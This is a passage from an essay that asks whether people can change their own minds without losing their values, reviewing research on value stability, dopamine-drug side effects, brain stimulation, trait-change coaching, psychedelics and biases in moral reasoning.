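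Ellenberg's point applies to values too. If a woman thinks security is equally likely to become more or less important to her, her best single prediction is her present rating, even if she is certain it will change. Quoidbach and colleagues asked 1,163 other people how much they had changed, or would change, "as a person", and found the same gap. This largely answers Ellenberg's objection for change in general, but it doesn't show that people underestimate changes in their values.

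Other researchers have found explanations that don't require people to misjudge the future. *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change* reports that British participants expected their values to change less than they remembered them changing, while Chinese participants expected about as much change as they remembered. British participants also felt further from their past selves, and people seem to treat that distance as a sign of change. In *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits*, young adults thought they had become more open and extraverted but expected both traits to level off. Those predictions may have been sensible, since this is roughly what happens as people age. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) reports from German surveys that values keep changing in adulthood,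 but more slowly than before, so people who expect to change less than they already have may well be right.

A recent study with much better data on real change supports the idea that people expect too much stability, at least in personality. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) asked 887 Americans how much 25 characteristics change over a lifetime. Participants rated personality traits as changing less than nearly all the others. But in surveys that followed 166,971 people in four countries, personality changed about as much as characteristics like income and self-esteem, and often more. The participants were judging people in general, however, not themselves, and the misconception seemed to be limited to personality.

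On this evidence, many people probably underestimate how much their personalities will change, but it is unclear whether they make the same mistake about their values. The evidence is also about ordinary life, and someone who is poor at predicting her next ten years might still be good at predicting the effect of one well-understood drug.

One explanation Quoidbach and colleagues suggest is that people may find it hard to imagine their values changing and take the difficulty as a sign that it won't happen. A careful person deliberately changing her own mind could easily do the same. She tries to imagine not caring about her brother, finds that she can't, and concludes that the change is safe.

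People who expect their present values to last may also invest too much in them. In the study's final experiment, people would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, but only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago play next week. Stoner (2020), in *Stable Strategies for Personal Development*, applies the point to enhancement. At sixteen he was serious about football and would gladly have accepted an upgrade that strengthened his body and dulled his curiosity about everything else. He gave up the sport before he was eighteen because too many other things interested him, and he is relieved that nobody offered him the upgrade. At sixteen he would have been wrong to expect football to go on mattering to him, but the upgrade might have made that expectation come true. He would then have kept his values by the standard of prior endorsement, but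 he would have been worse off.

### Predicting a mood and predicting a value

A person can correctly predict her mood after a change but be wrong about what she will value, as the contented drug taker was. A new father can make the opposite mistake when he expects joy and gets months of exhaustion, but loves his child as much as he thought he would.

People also get far more practice at predicting their moods than at predicting changes in their values. Someone who dreads the dentist finds out within a day whether she was right to, and she can test her prediction again in six months. Values usually change slowly, and few people write down a forecast to check later. According to the John Templeton Foundation, Paul and a colleague are surveying expectant parents before and after the birth, but mainly to learn whether parents feel they have discovered something they couldn't have known otherwise.

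The students in the election study could accurately predict how they would feel about the result because they knew which candidate they wanted, and hardly any of them can have switched sides in three weeks. A change of values would remove that stable preference. If a pill had turned McCain's supporters into Obama's on election night, their predictions would have been badly wrong, however well they understood their own emotions.

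When people imagine a future event, they react to it with their current values. This works well as long as their values stay the same, but it can mislead someone considering a change that might alter those values. Suppose a woman wants to stop being afraid of her employer. She imagines asking for a raise, and pictures herself as calm and just as considerate as she is today. If some of her consideration for other people comes from fear of displeasing them, the picture is wrong. Imagining the scene in more detail won't correct it, because she is still as considerate as she was before and will picture herself that way each time.

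## What drugs, brain implants and deliberate training have done to people's values

Someone who can't imagine having different values can still learn from people whose minds have already changed. Many people take drugs that act on motivation, some have electrodes in their brains, and others have joined experiments that aimed to alter their character. None of them could control the changes precisely, but their experience may show whether changing one part of the mind tends to affect other parts, and whether anyone could have predicted those effects.

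### How much values change on their own

Most research on this uses a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who sorts what people care about into ten broad values: universalism (concern for all people and for nature), benevolence (concern for the people one is close to), conformity, tradition, security, power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation and self-direction. Schwartz arranges them in a circle so that neighbouring values share goals and opposite values conflict. For example, someone who wants to protect everyone's welfare will find it hard to seek power over others as well.

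Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues (2016), in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, gave 270 people in their twenties the same questionnaire three times, four years apart. On a measure where 1 would mean that nobody changed rank relative to the others, the average for the ten values was 0.69 over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four. For three quarters of the participants, their own order of priorities correlated with their order four years earlier at above 0.45 in the first period and above 0.61 in the second.

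Figures like these make values look less stable than they are, because people don't answer a questionnaire exactly the same way twice. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (Smallenbroek and Stanciu, 2024) reports that earlier studies found an average correlation of 0.75 after six weeks and 0.56 after one to two years. Few people's values can have changed much in six weeks. If 0.75 is roughly what a group with perfectly steady values would score, the real stability over one to two years is closer to 0.56/0.75, or about 0.75. This correction is rough because the figures come from different groups of people.

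People's most important values also seem to be their steadiest. Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, followed 2,875 Australian adults for two years and found that their more important values changed less than their less important ones. Personality traits did not follow this pattern. A very outgoing person's outgoingness was no steadier than anyone else's, and extreme traits were often slightly less stable. This is encouraging for people who want to change their own minds carefully and mainly want to protect the few things they care about most.

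Even major life changes seem to have only modest effects on people's values. *Intra-Individual Value Change in Adulthood*, a review of 25 groups of adults, found that values were moderately to highly stable, even through potentially life-changing transitions. The changes were small and rarely went in the direction that theories predicted. One study cited in the review found that new mothers' priorities moved towards conservation, Schwartz's term for security, conformity and tradition together. A woman who knows this can foresee one way motherhood might change her priorities without having to imagine what it is like.

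She would learn much less from the general effects of age. Smallenbroek and Stanciu analysed answers from 10,860 Dutch adults over 11 years and found that values keep changing after 25, more so in younger adults, and that universalism gains importance throughout. German adults also came to care more about other people's welfare and about conservation as they got older. But a three-year study in New Zealand found that concern for both declined.

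These studies have two limits as a comparison for the effects of drugs or training. First, correlations can miss a change that everyone shares. If all the participants came to care less about achievement by the same amount, the differences between them would stay the same and the correlation would be 1. The average importance of achievement did fall in the study by Vecchione and colleagues. Second, nobody asked the participants at the start which changes they would object to, so we can't tell from the studies how much of the change in their values was drift. Still, if someone's priorities reverse within months of starting a treatment, ordinary change is an unlikely explanation.

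### Drugs that made people gamble

Parkinson's disease deprives the brain of dopamine, a chemical that helps control movement and helps people learn from rewards. Dopamine agonists are drugs that act on the same receptors as dopamine. Patients take them to move more easily, but some then start to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively. Doctors call these behaviours impulse-control disorders.

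In a study of 3,090 Parkinson's patients in the United States and Canada, 13.6 per cent had an impulse control disorder at the time, as did 17.1 per cent of those taking dopamine agonists (HealthDay, *Parkinson's Drugs Tied to Compulsive Behaviors*, 2010). Estimates vary widely by country and method. Wolfschlag, Ståhl and colleagues reviewed 349 studies in *Clinical aspects of impulsive-compulsive behaviors under dopaminergic treatment* (2026) and found that most estimates fell between 15 and 35 per cent, though rates were about 6 per cent in some East Asian groups and above 50 per cent in some groups elsewhere.

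These figures count only the people affected at one moment, and the risk over several years is higher. In *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease*, Corvol and colleagues (2018) followed 411 French patients for up to five years. At the start, 306 had no impulse-control disorder. According to MDedge's *Impulse control disorders in Parkinson's patients may be higher than thought*, 94 of the 306 developed one, and only four of those 94 had never taken a dopamine agonist. Most patients did not complete five years of follow-up, so the researchers estimated the five-year risk as 51.5 per cent for people who had ever taken an agonist and 12.4 per cent for people who had not. The second figure is very uncertain because so few patients had never taken an agonist.

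Nobody assigned the drugs at random, so patients who took them may have differed from the start in ways that made them more likely to gamble. But it is hard to explain the results without the drugs. In the French study, the disorders gradually went away after patients stopped taking them. Disorders were also more common with larger doses and longer treatment in that study, though Wolfschlag and colleagues note that many other studies have found no effect of dose. They also report compulsive behaviour in 7 to 40 per cent of people who take similar drugs for restless legs, so Parkinson's disease can't be the whole cause.

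How often people recover depends on whether they stop the drug, and many can't easily do so. Wirth, Goetsch and colleagues, in *Prognosis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease*, followed 78 patients who already had a disorder and found that 53.8 per cent still had one about four years later. This may not reflect lasting damage, because doctors considered withdrawing the agonist from only about one in five of these patients. After doctors adjusted their drugs, these patients became slower or stiffer more often than patients who had started the study without a disorder. *Evolution of impulsive–compulsive behaviors and cognition in Parkinson's disease* reports that, in a wider group of patients followed for four years, the behaviour went away in nearly 30 per cent and persisted in 13 per cent.

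These studies measured behaviour, not values, and different changes can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a retired teacher on one of these drugs loses his savings at a casino. He may care about his family's security as much as ever but be unable to resist gambling, in which case his values haven't changed. Or he may have come to care about gambling for its own sake and think it was worth losing his savings. The gradual recovery after stopping the drug fits the first explanation a little better, but it doesn't rule out the second, since values changed by a drug might also change back without it.

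Some patients develop hobbyism, in which they give excessive time to something they enjoy. Hobbyism looks more like a new value than gambling does. If a woman takes an agonist and begins to paint for ten hours a day, she may say that painting has become one of the most important things in her life, and she may be right. Whether this counts as drift depends on what she would have said about it before the treatment. She took the drug to move better, and she might well have approved of an interest in painting but objected to missing her grandchildren's birthdays for it.

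The researchers also did not check whether other values changed. Wolfschlag and colleagues list debts, distress, anger and social withdrawal among the effects on patients' families. A patient who runs up those debts acts as if his family matters less to him, but he would act the same way if he had lost control of himself.

The time it took to discover the side effect may be the most instructive part for premise 2. *Evaluating impulse control disorders in people with Parkinson's disease* dates the first publication of the link to 2006, several years after the newer dopamine agonists came into use, but the review by Wolfschlag and colleagues includes studies from as early as 2003. Either way, the first patients to take these drugs could not have foreseen the effect by thinking carefully, because even the doctors prescribing them didn't know about it.

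A patient can now do much better, if someone tells her. In a Swedish study of people who had developed such behaviour, Wolfschlag, Cedergren Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Recognition, management, and patient perspectives of impulsive-compulsive disorders in Parkinson's disease*, found that staff had warned only a third of the patients at the start of treatment. Even with a warning, she would know her chances only roughly. Younger patients are at greater risk. Men are more likely to gamble or become compulsive about sex, and women seem more likely to shop or overeat. She could reasonably decide that being able to walk was worth the risk, but no amount of introspection would tell her beforehand whether she would be one of the people who gamble. (Many patients don't report the change afterwards either.)

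### The woman with the stimulator

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) is the original report of a case that writers on self-modification often mention. A 48-year-old woman had an electrode in her right thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, and could stimulate it by pressing a button. The stimulation gave her erotic sensations, and she came to press the button compulsively.

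Later retellings give different reasons for her electrode. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* calls her an epileptic patient, while Gizmodo's *The Curious Case of a Woman Addicted to Her Brain Implant* describes more than ten years of chronic pain after an injury. The second is more plausible because the report appeared in the journal *Pain*.

*Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (Mind Hacks, 2008) describes a woman with a brain implant who, at the worst times, used the stimulator all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She developed a chronic sore on the fingertip she used to turn the dial, and she often tampered with the device to make it stronger. Over two years she also developed attacks of anxiety and feelings of unreality, and became almost completely inactive. Sometimes she begged someone to limit her access to the stimulator, then demanded it back after a short break.

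Portenoy and colleagues concluded that people can become addicted to deep brain stimulation. That doesn't establish that the stimulator changed what the patient valued. Her pleas suggest that, at least some of the time, she wanted not to act on her desire for it. She therefore resembles Frankfurt's unwilling addict, whose behaviour goes against her own values, much more than his wanton. Nobody measured her values, so we can't tell whether she had changed her mind about what mattered when she demanded the device back, or whether her craving was simply stronger than her judgement.

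Pressing the button didn't necessarily mean she enjoyed it, either. *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, a report on two other patients, found that people will stimulate parts of their brains at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. Inferring a person's values from how she uses a device like this is risky, even when she uses it thousands of times.

Her case can show that this is possible, but not how often it happens. It is also the kind of case that other people can hardly miss. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* treats this as a reason to worry less about such traps, because they usually make a person less capable in most areas of life. The essay is more concerned about changes that leave a person fully functional, such as having less empathy for outsiders. I think this distinction is useful, and it also helps explain which cases reach the medical literature. Doctors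 will notice a woman who spends all day at a dial, and they may describe her in a journal. If an implant had made her slightly colder towards strangers, and she had kept her job and her appointments, probably nobody would have written it up.

### Whether deep brain stimulation changes personality

Surgeons use deep brain stimulation mainly to treat movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease. They implant electrodes that deliver current to a chosen part of the brain. The treatment works well for tremor and stiffness, but some patients and families have said it turned the patient into a different person.

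*Clarifying the Normative Significance of 'Personality Changes' Following Deep Brain Stimulation* (Pugh, 2020) describes Parkinson's patients who became hypersexual after this treatment and others who became more apathetic. Either change could matter a great deal to someone carefully modifying their own mind. An apathetic woman may still think that her brother's happiness is important but never phone him.

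Other researchers think ethicists have made far too much of such cases. Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen searched more than 1,500 articles for a 2018 paper and found that a growing number of ethicists mentioned changes to personality or identity, but very few studies had collected evidence of them. *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* likewise describes the ethical debates about personality as largely speculative. Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021), in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, point to a lack of randomised trials. Without such trials, it is hard to separate the effects of the current from those of a worsening illness or of changes to the patient's drugs after surgery.

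The disagreement is also partly about what "personality" means. According to *Becoming more oneself?*, an article about patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder, Synofzik and Schlaepfer proposed a broad definition that includes basic sensory and motor states. By that definition, a treatment that steadies a man's hand changes his personality. Others might count only changes in character, and there is no agreed definition. A figure for how many patients undergo "personality change" is therefore little use for judging whether their values stayed the same.

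The sceptics are right that the evidence of change is weak, but this doesn't show that nothing changed, because few researchers may have looked for an effect systematically. To assess prior endorsement, researchers need to know whether patients keep the characteristics they cared about before surgery. A man who valued his stubbornness has reason to object to losing it, even if everyone else finds him easier to live with. Wilt and colleagues review some methods that start from the characteristics patients themselves value, and these seem much more promising than a standard personality questionnaire.

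Deep brain stimulation can also affect motivation in more welcome ways. In the Swedish study of people with impulse-control problems, six of the nine patients who began the treatment said their compulsive behaviour improved afterwards, and none said it got worse. Larger studies have had mixed results.

In psychiatry, a patient may want their personality to change. Synofzik and Schlaepfer suggest that if a depressed patient's personality stays the same, the treatment has failed. *Personal and relational changes following deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression* reports that many patients hope to get back the self they had before they became ill. Suppose depression has left a woman unable to care about her friends, and after treatment she cares about them again. This change in her values isn't drift, because she asked for it.

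Unlike Paul's would-be vampire, who can't know what her new life will be like, the depressed woman has already lived the life she wants to return to, so she is unusually well placed to foresee it. Most of the patients in that study had become depressed as adults, so they could remember being adults without depression. The researchers still warn that nobody should expect years or decades of depression to leave them unchanged. The careful self-modifier can also rely on memory if she wants to recover an ability she used to have, but not if she wants one she has never had.

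### People who set out to change their traits

Psychologists have also run experiments in which people choose their own changes. Hudson and Fraley (2015), in *Volitional Personality Trait Change*, asked students which personality traits they wanted to change and followed them for 16 weeks. Students who wanted more of a trait, such as extraversion, tended to report that the trait increased and that their daily behaviour changed to match.

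Wanting to change helped, and so did one of the two methods Hudson and Fraley tested for assisting the students. The other had no effect. The successful method taught students to make specific plans that linked a situation to an action. A shy student might decide, for example, to introduce herself if she sat next to someone new in a lecture. A careful person could do this alone, using only reasoning and some persistence.

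In *Changing Personality Traits with the Help of a Digital Personality Change Intervention* (2021), Stieger and colleagues tested a more ambitious programme with 1,523 people. Participants chose a personality trait to increase or decrease, and a smartphone app coached them for three months. A comparison group waited a month before starting. People who wanted to increase a trait reported a rise of about half a standard deviation, and those who wanted to decrease one reported a slightly larger fall. The changes remained three months after the coaching ended.

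Self-reports are a doubtful measure here, because someone who has worked for three months to become more organised will want to believe she has succeeded. Stieger and colleagues therefore also asked participants' friends, relatives and partners. These observers noticed the increases but rated them as smaller (0.35 standard deviations) than the participants did. The observers saw no clear change in people who had tried to reduce a trait.

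These are the most encouraging results for premise 2. People said in advance what they wanted to change, and on average they got some of it, so the intended changes almost automatically meet the standard of prior endorsement. But both experiments measured traits, not values. A student can learn to talk to strangers without caring about anything new, and the results can't show whether she also came to care more about being popular.

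Whether changing a trait also changes a person's values may depend on the trait. Smallenbroek and Stanciu report that agreeable people tend to give more weight to universalism, benevolence, conformity and tradition, and less to power. Conscientious people give more weight to achievement, conformity and security. Emotional stability seems unrelated to values. If traits and values change together within a person as they vary together across people, a woman who trains herself to worry less can probably do so without changing her values. If she trains herself to be more agreeable, she may also become more conformist, which she might not have wanted. This is an extrapolation, since the differences between people could have arisen in childhood and might not respond to three months of coaching.

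### Exercises that strengthen one value

A few experiments have tried to change values directly. Arieli, Grant and Sagiv (2014), in *Convincing Yourself to Care About Others*, designed a short exercise to make people care more about benevolence. Participants learned why helping others matters and then wrote persuasively about it. Afterwards they placed more importance on benevolence than a comparison group did and were more willing to volunteer.

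This measures what the careful self-modifier wants to know, but it has limits. A person who has just written an essay in favour of kindness may rate kindness highly out of consistency or politeness. The participants also had not asked to become more benevolent. Most would probably not have objected, because few people think they care too much about others, so it is hard to call the change drift. The review of value change in adulthood describes the evidence from such experiments as preliminary.

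An exercise that strengthens one value may also weaken others. In *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values* (2009), Maio and colleagues got people to change one group of values. Compatible values also became more important to them, and conflicting values became less important. Values that were neither neighbours nor opposites on Schwartz's circle stayed about the same. In the study of people in their twenties, Vecchione and colleagues found that values changed in a similar pattern around the circle over eight years without any intervention.

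Some of this may come from how psychologists score the questionnaires. Smallenbroek and Stanciu, like many others in the field, subtract each person's average rating across all items from their rating for each value. Suppose a woman rates ten values, each with one item, at 5 out of 7. Later she cares more about benevolence and rates it 6, leaving the others at 5. Her average rises to 5.1, so benevolence scores +0.9 and the other nine values drop from 0 to −0.1, even though she cares about them as much as before. But this scoring lowers all nine equally. It can't explain why neighbouring values rise while opposite ones fall, so at least part of the pattern is probably real.

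If it is, the pattern is useful for premise 2, because it would let someone predict a side effect of a change she wants. A woman who makes herself more ambitious should expect to care a little less about other people's welfare, and could decide whether to accept that. But this may not be a side effect at all, if caring more about one thing just means being more willing to give up something else for it. In that case, even someone who could edit her values perfectly couldn't strengthen one without affecting its opposite. If she cares more about her work than before, she will sometimes choose it over her brother when she would once have chosen him, even if her love for him hasn't changed.

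Thinking about one's values can also change them. Maio and Olson (1998), in *Values as Truisms*, argued that people hold many of their values without ever having considered why. When they asked participants to analyse their reasons for certain values, the participants' ratings of those values changed. The ratings changed less among people who had first received arguments supporting the values. This poses a risk for someone carefully changing her own mind, because she examines her reasons as part of protecting her values. The risk may be smaller for her, since she has presumably thought about her values many times already, and the effect seems to arise when people look for reasons they have never needed before.

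### Psychedelics and beliefs

Psychedelic drugs such as psilocybin can change people's outlook after a single dose. Timmermann and colleagues (2021), in *Psychedelics Alter Metaphysical Beliefs*, questioned people online before and after they took a psychedelic. On average, people moved away from the view that everything is physical and towards the view that mind is present throughout nature, and this change lasted at least six months. People who were more impressionable beforehand were more likely to change.

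People who plan to take a psychedelic may already be open to a new outlook, and they may take the drug among people who share that outlook. To address this, the researchers also used data from a clinical trial in which depressed patients had received either psilocybin or an ordinary antidepressant, and found a similar shift. But patients can usually tell whether they have had a strong psychedelic, so their expectations could still explain part of the result.

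Someone could change her beliefs about matter and mind and keep all her values. But these beliefs can determine what a value applies to. If a woman who cares about every conscious being comes to think that trees are conscious, she will start to care about trees. Brewer would call this factual correction if she is right about trees. If she is wrong, she has the same values but will act on them in ways her earlier self would have thought absurd. Prior endorsement doesn't handle this case neatly, because her earlier self would approve of the value but object to the belief.

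There is a little evidence about attitudes closer to values. Lyons and Carhart-Harris (2018) gave psilocybin to people with depression that other treatments had not helped. A week later, the patients felt more connected to nature and held less authoritarian political views. The study compared only seven patients with seven healthy people who did not take the drug. The patients took psilocybin to treat their depression, not to change their politics. Some of the change may have come from feeling better rather than from a direct effect of the drug on their values.

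### From blunt tools to precise ones

A defender of careful self-modification can reply that most of these side effects come from crude tools. A pill for Parkinson's disease reaches dopamine receptors all over the brain, including many that aren't involved in movement. A tool that could act on individual cells might help a patient walk again without changing his interest in gambling.

If separate brain cells handle movement and reward, a more precise editor could change one without changing the other. If some of the same cells handle both, even an editor that changed exactly the intended cells would affect both. The effects of dopamine agonists don't show which is true of memory, or of fear of one's employer. They do show that two abilities, such as walking steadily and resisting a bet, can depend on the same chemical even though nobody would guess from introspection that they were related.

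Precision also failed to help the woman with the stimulator. Her electrode acted on a small region of the brain, and she could adjust the current herself, but stimulating that region also did something else. Suber anticipated this problem when he predicted that people would have precise tools long before they knew where to apply them.

The successes aren't good evidence about precise editing either. The students who became more outgoing did so over months by behaving differently in ordinary situations, so they could have noticed if they disliked the result and stopped. An edit to the brain could produce the same increase overnight, leaving no time for the rest of the person's character to adjust or for the person to object. The tools studied also seem able to change people only modestly, so we can learn little from these results about someone who doubles her concentration.

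Predictions based on other people's experience also depend on how many people have already made the change and what researchers measured. Impulse-control disorders were common enough to appear in a group of a few hundred patients, and they caused debts that were hard to miss. Suppose that an edit for better memory makes one person in a thousand stop loving her family. Researchers would need about 3,000 people to have the edit for a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one such case, since 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is roughly 0.95. They would also have to ask those people about their families as well as their memory.

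## Whether careful reasoning catches its own mistakes

Suppose the careful self-modifier feels guilty most evenings about how seldom she phones her brother, and is considering an edit that would reduce her guilt. She has read the statistics on the edit and tried to imagine life afterwards. Premise 3 of the stepwise argument is that she will reason soundly from all this to a decision.

Her reasoning could go wrong in two ways. Guilt is unpleasant, so she may want to conclude that hers does no good, and that wish may influence how she thinks. Or something irrelevant may sway her, such as which memory came to mind first. She can often guess which way a wish is pushing her if she is honest about what she hopes to find. But the order in which memories came to mind could push her either way, and she would have no reason to suspect it.

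### Reasoning towards a wanted conclusion

Psychologists call the first fault motivated reasoning. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, distinguished people who want the right answer from people who want a particular answer. Those who want a particular answer can't just believe what they like. They try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and they accept the conclusion only if they succeed. But what they want to believe affects which memories and rules they find as they build the case. They don't notice this effect because each thing they find may be true.

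In one set of experiments that Kunda reviewed, researchers led some students to think that introverts do better academically and others to think that extraverts do. When asked to recall their own past behaviour, students in the first group remembered more introverted behaviour, and remembered it faster. Students' views of themselves shifted too, but extraverts still thought themselves much more extraverted than introverts did, whichever claim they had heard.

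Reassuringly, a woman who loves her brother probably can't persuade herself that he never mattered, though she could more easily persuade herself that she is already a considerate sister. People are especially likely to rate themselves above average on traits with no fixed definition, because each person can choose a flattering one. "Considerate" might mean phoning every week, or just being willing to help in an emergency, even if none ever happens.

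Critics in the 1970s objected that people might reach flattering conclusions simply because those conclusions fitted what they already believed. Kunda's best reply concerned experiments in which people act against their attitudes and then change the attitudes to match. They do this only if they feel agitation they can't blame on anything else, which a purely intellectual inference wouldn't require. The objection remains plausible for other experiments. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) lists how to tell whether a given bias comes from a motive as one of the field's open questions.

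Hutmacher and colleagues also argue that the more central a value is to people's idea of themselves, the more likely they are to reason this way about it. This tendency might protect the careful self-modifier's deepest values, since she would resist arguments against them. But if she badly wants an edit and cannot bear to think of herself as someone who would risk her love for her brother, it might also lead her to dismiss good evidence that the edit threatens that love.

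Wanting to be accurate does help. People who expect to justify their judgements to others rely less on first impressions and stereotypes. But in two studies that Kunda cites, this worked only if people were told they would have to justify themselves before they saw the evidence. Telling them afterwards, just before they gave their verdict, made no difference. So if she resolves to be fair only after months of reading about the benefits of the edit, it may be too late. Her resolution also won't help if she knows no better way to reason. In one experiment, the people who tried harder gave more weight to irrelevant details.

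A more specific instruction can work better. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the Opposite*, asked people with strong views on the death penalty to evaluate research about it. Asking them to be as unbiased as possible had no effect. Their bias fell considerably when they were asked whether they would have judged the same study the same way if it had found the opposite. A person can ask herself this question alone, so the study is some of the better evidence for careful reasoning without outside help.

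### The same cases in a different order

Professional philosophers should be good at resisting irrelevant influences on moral judgement, since they have practised careful moral reasoning for years. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) compared them with other academics and with people outside universities, using cases that most philosophers know well.

In the two best-known cases, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In Switch, a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Push, she can stop it only by shoving someone into its path. Most people think pushing is worse. Many philosophers explain this with the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good result than as a foreseen side effect.

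People who read the Switch case first tended to accept diverting the boxcar but still condemn the push. People who read the Push case first condemned the push, then often judged the switch more harshly to match. The order therefore affected how many people rated the two acts as morally equal. It affected philosophers, including 91 with a doctorate in philosophy and a specialism or competence in ethics, about as much as everyone else.

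Schwitzgebel and Cushman then tried to eliminate the effect. For *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), they recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They made half of the participants wait 15 seconds before answering each question, and asked them to consider arguments for and against their first reaction and how they might respond to a different version of the case. These participants took about twice as long as the others on the boxcar cases. Some participants read a version of Push in which the bystander drops the victim through a trapdoor.

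| Who rated the two acts as equal | Switch first | Switch second |
|---|---|---|
| First study, philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| First study, philosophers with a doctorate and competence in ethics | 50% | 75% |
| Second study, all participants, Push and Switch | 24% | 45% |
| Second study, all participants, trapdoor and Switch | 46% | 70% |
| Second study, philosophy professors specialising in ethics | 26% | 56% |

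Reflection did not reduce the effect of the order in which the cases were presented. Neither did familiarity with the cases or expertise on them, which a fifth of the philosophers claimed. The order influenced the 40 per cent who said they had held a stable opinion before the study as much as it influenced the rest.

Because people were randomly assigned an order, the gap between 24 and 45 per cent implies that order determined the answer for at least roughly one person in five. It may have made no difference to the rest. Someone deciding about her guilt can't tell from this which group she belongs to, and the results for stable opinions suggest that how certain she feels won't help her find out.

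Wording mattered even more. Participants imagined a disease that would kill 800 people and chose between two programmes, one certain to save 200 and the other with a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Both save 200 on average. Among philosophers, 32 per cent chose the gamble when the description gave the number who would be saved, and 79 per cent chose it when the description gave the number who would die. A woman might likewise accept an edit if told that 95 per cent of people still love their siblings afterwards, and refuse the same edit if told that 5 per cent stop.

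### Whether principles shift too

The first study gave reason to doubt that philosophers can rely on their principles to correct bad judgements about cases, because the order in which they read the cases seemed to affect the principles too. At the end, when all participants had read every case and so had the same information, the researchers asked them about the doctrine of the double effect. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel 2012) reports that 62 per cent of philosophers who had read Switch before Push endorsed the doctrine, against 46 per cent of those who had read Push first. The researchers had also varied the order of a second pair of cases, about whether a drunk driver who hits a girl is worse than one who hits a tree. When both orders favoured treating the paired cases differently, 70 per cent endorsed the doctrine, compared with 28 per cent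 when both favoured treating them alike.

Schwitzgebel thinks philosophers often use their skill to choose principles that justify judgements they have already made for other reasons. But the effect did not replicate in the second study, where 59 per cent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after reading Switch first and 62 per cent after reading it second, a difference well within chance. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that changes to the questionnaire may explain this. They did find that 32 per cent of philosophers who had read the trapdoor case called face-to-face harm morally better than impersonal harm, compared with 22 per cent of those who had read Push. Overall, there is strong evidence that irrelevant details change judgements about cases, but the evidence that they also change principles is mixed.

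In *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, Rini doubts that these studies test expertise. A philosopher who has taught the boxcar cases for years should remember her answer, and the order of the cases can't change what she remembers. Rini suggests that the philosophers whose answers shifted with the order may never have settled on one, and so would probably not have built a theory on it. The second study partly answers this objection, because the order affected philosophers who said their opinions were stable as much as it affected the others. But professors may not like to admit that their opinions are unstable, so what they say about their stability is imperfect evidence.

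A later experiment had slightly better results for philosophers. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann tested moral philosophers and laypeople on five ways of framing a case. Framing influenced both groups overall. The effect was smaller among the philosophers, but the difference could have been chance. In one case, which described an act as either saving five swimmers or killing a fisherman, the wording clearly affected only the laypeople. Horvath and Wiegmann admit that this result wouldn't survive a correction for testing several cases at once. They add that philosophers couldn't have predicted by reflection alone which framings they would resist, which is a problem for anyone who has to decide that way when to trust their own judgment.

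### When giving reasons makes things worse

Careful people usually try to say why they prefer one thing to another. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking Too Much*, tested whether this improves people's preferences. They gave 49 students five strawberry jams that trained tasters had ranked from best to nearly worst. Students who first listed their reasons for liking or disliking each jam gave ratings that correlated with the tasters' at only 0.11 on average, compared with 0.55 for the other students. In a second experiment, students who analysed their reasons for choosing university courses were less likely to pick the ones that earlier students had rated highly.

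Wilson and Schooler's explanation is that people list the reasons that are easiest to put into words, which may not be what made them like the jam, and then adjust their preference to fit the list. This is plausible because people often misreport the causes of their choices.

A student who likes the jam professional tasters rank worst hasn't made a mistake. Wilson and colleagues answered this objection in a 1993 experiment in which students chose a poster to take home. Those who had analysed their reasons chose different kinds of poster from those who hadn't, and were less pleased with them a few weeks later.

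The finding has held up best in a limited form. McMackin and Slovic (2000) found that giving reasons made people worse at judging how much others would like an advertisement but better at estimating quantities such as the length of the Amazon. Nieuwenstein and colleagues (2015) tested the bolder claim that people choose better after being distracted than after thinking, and found no support for it in a large replication or in a meta-analysis of earlier experiments. The research suggests that people should be wary of explaining preferences that rest largely on feeling, but it gives no general reason to stop thinking.

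The decision about guilt involves both kinds of question. Working out how often the edit has side effects is like estimating the length of a river, and she should do it step by step. Deciding how much she would miss her guilt is more like judging jam. She can easily put into words that guilt makes her unhappy, but not whatever it contributes to her affection for her brother, so a written list may favour the edit even if she has no wish to deceive herself. She could write down her overall preference before listing her reasons and, if it then changes a lot, look into why before acting on the change.

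### Teaching and argument

Philosophical argument can change what people do. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer divided 1,332 university students into two groups, one studying the ethics of eating meat and the other charitable giving. Each group read an article, could watch a related video, and spent 50 minutes in a discussion class. The researchers then examined 13,642 campus restaurant receipts from 495 of the students.

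Before the classes, 52 per cent of purchases of at least $4.99 included meat in both groups. Afterwards, the figure fell to 45 per cent among students who had studied meat and stayed at 52 per cent among those who had studied charity. In the meat group, 43 per cent also agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 per cent in the charity group. The same researchers found a similar fall in meat purchases in a follow-up study published in 2021.

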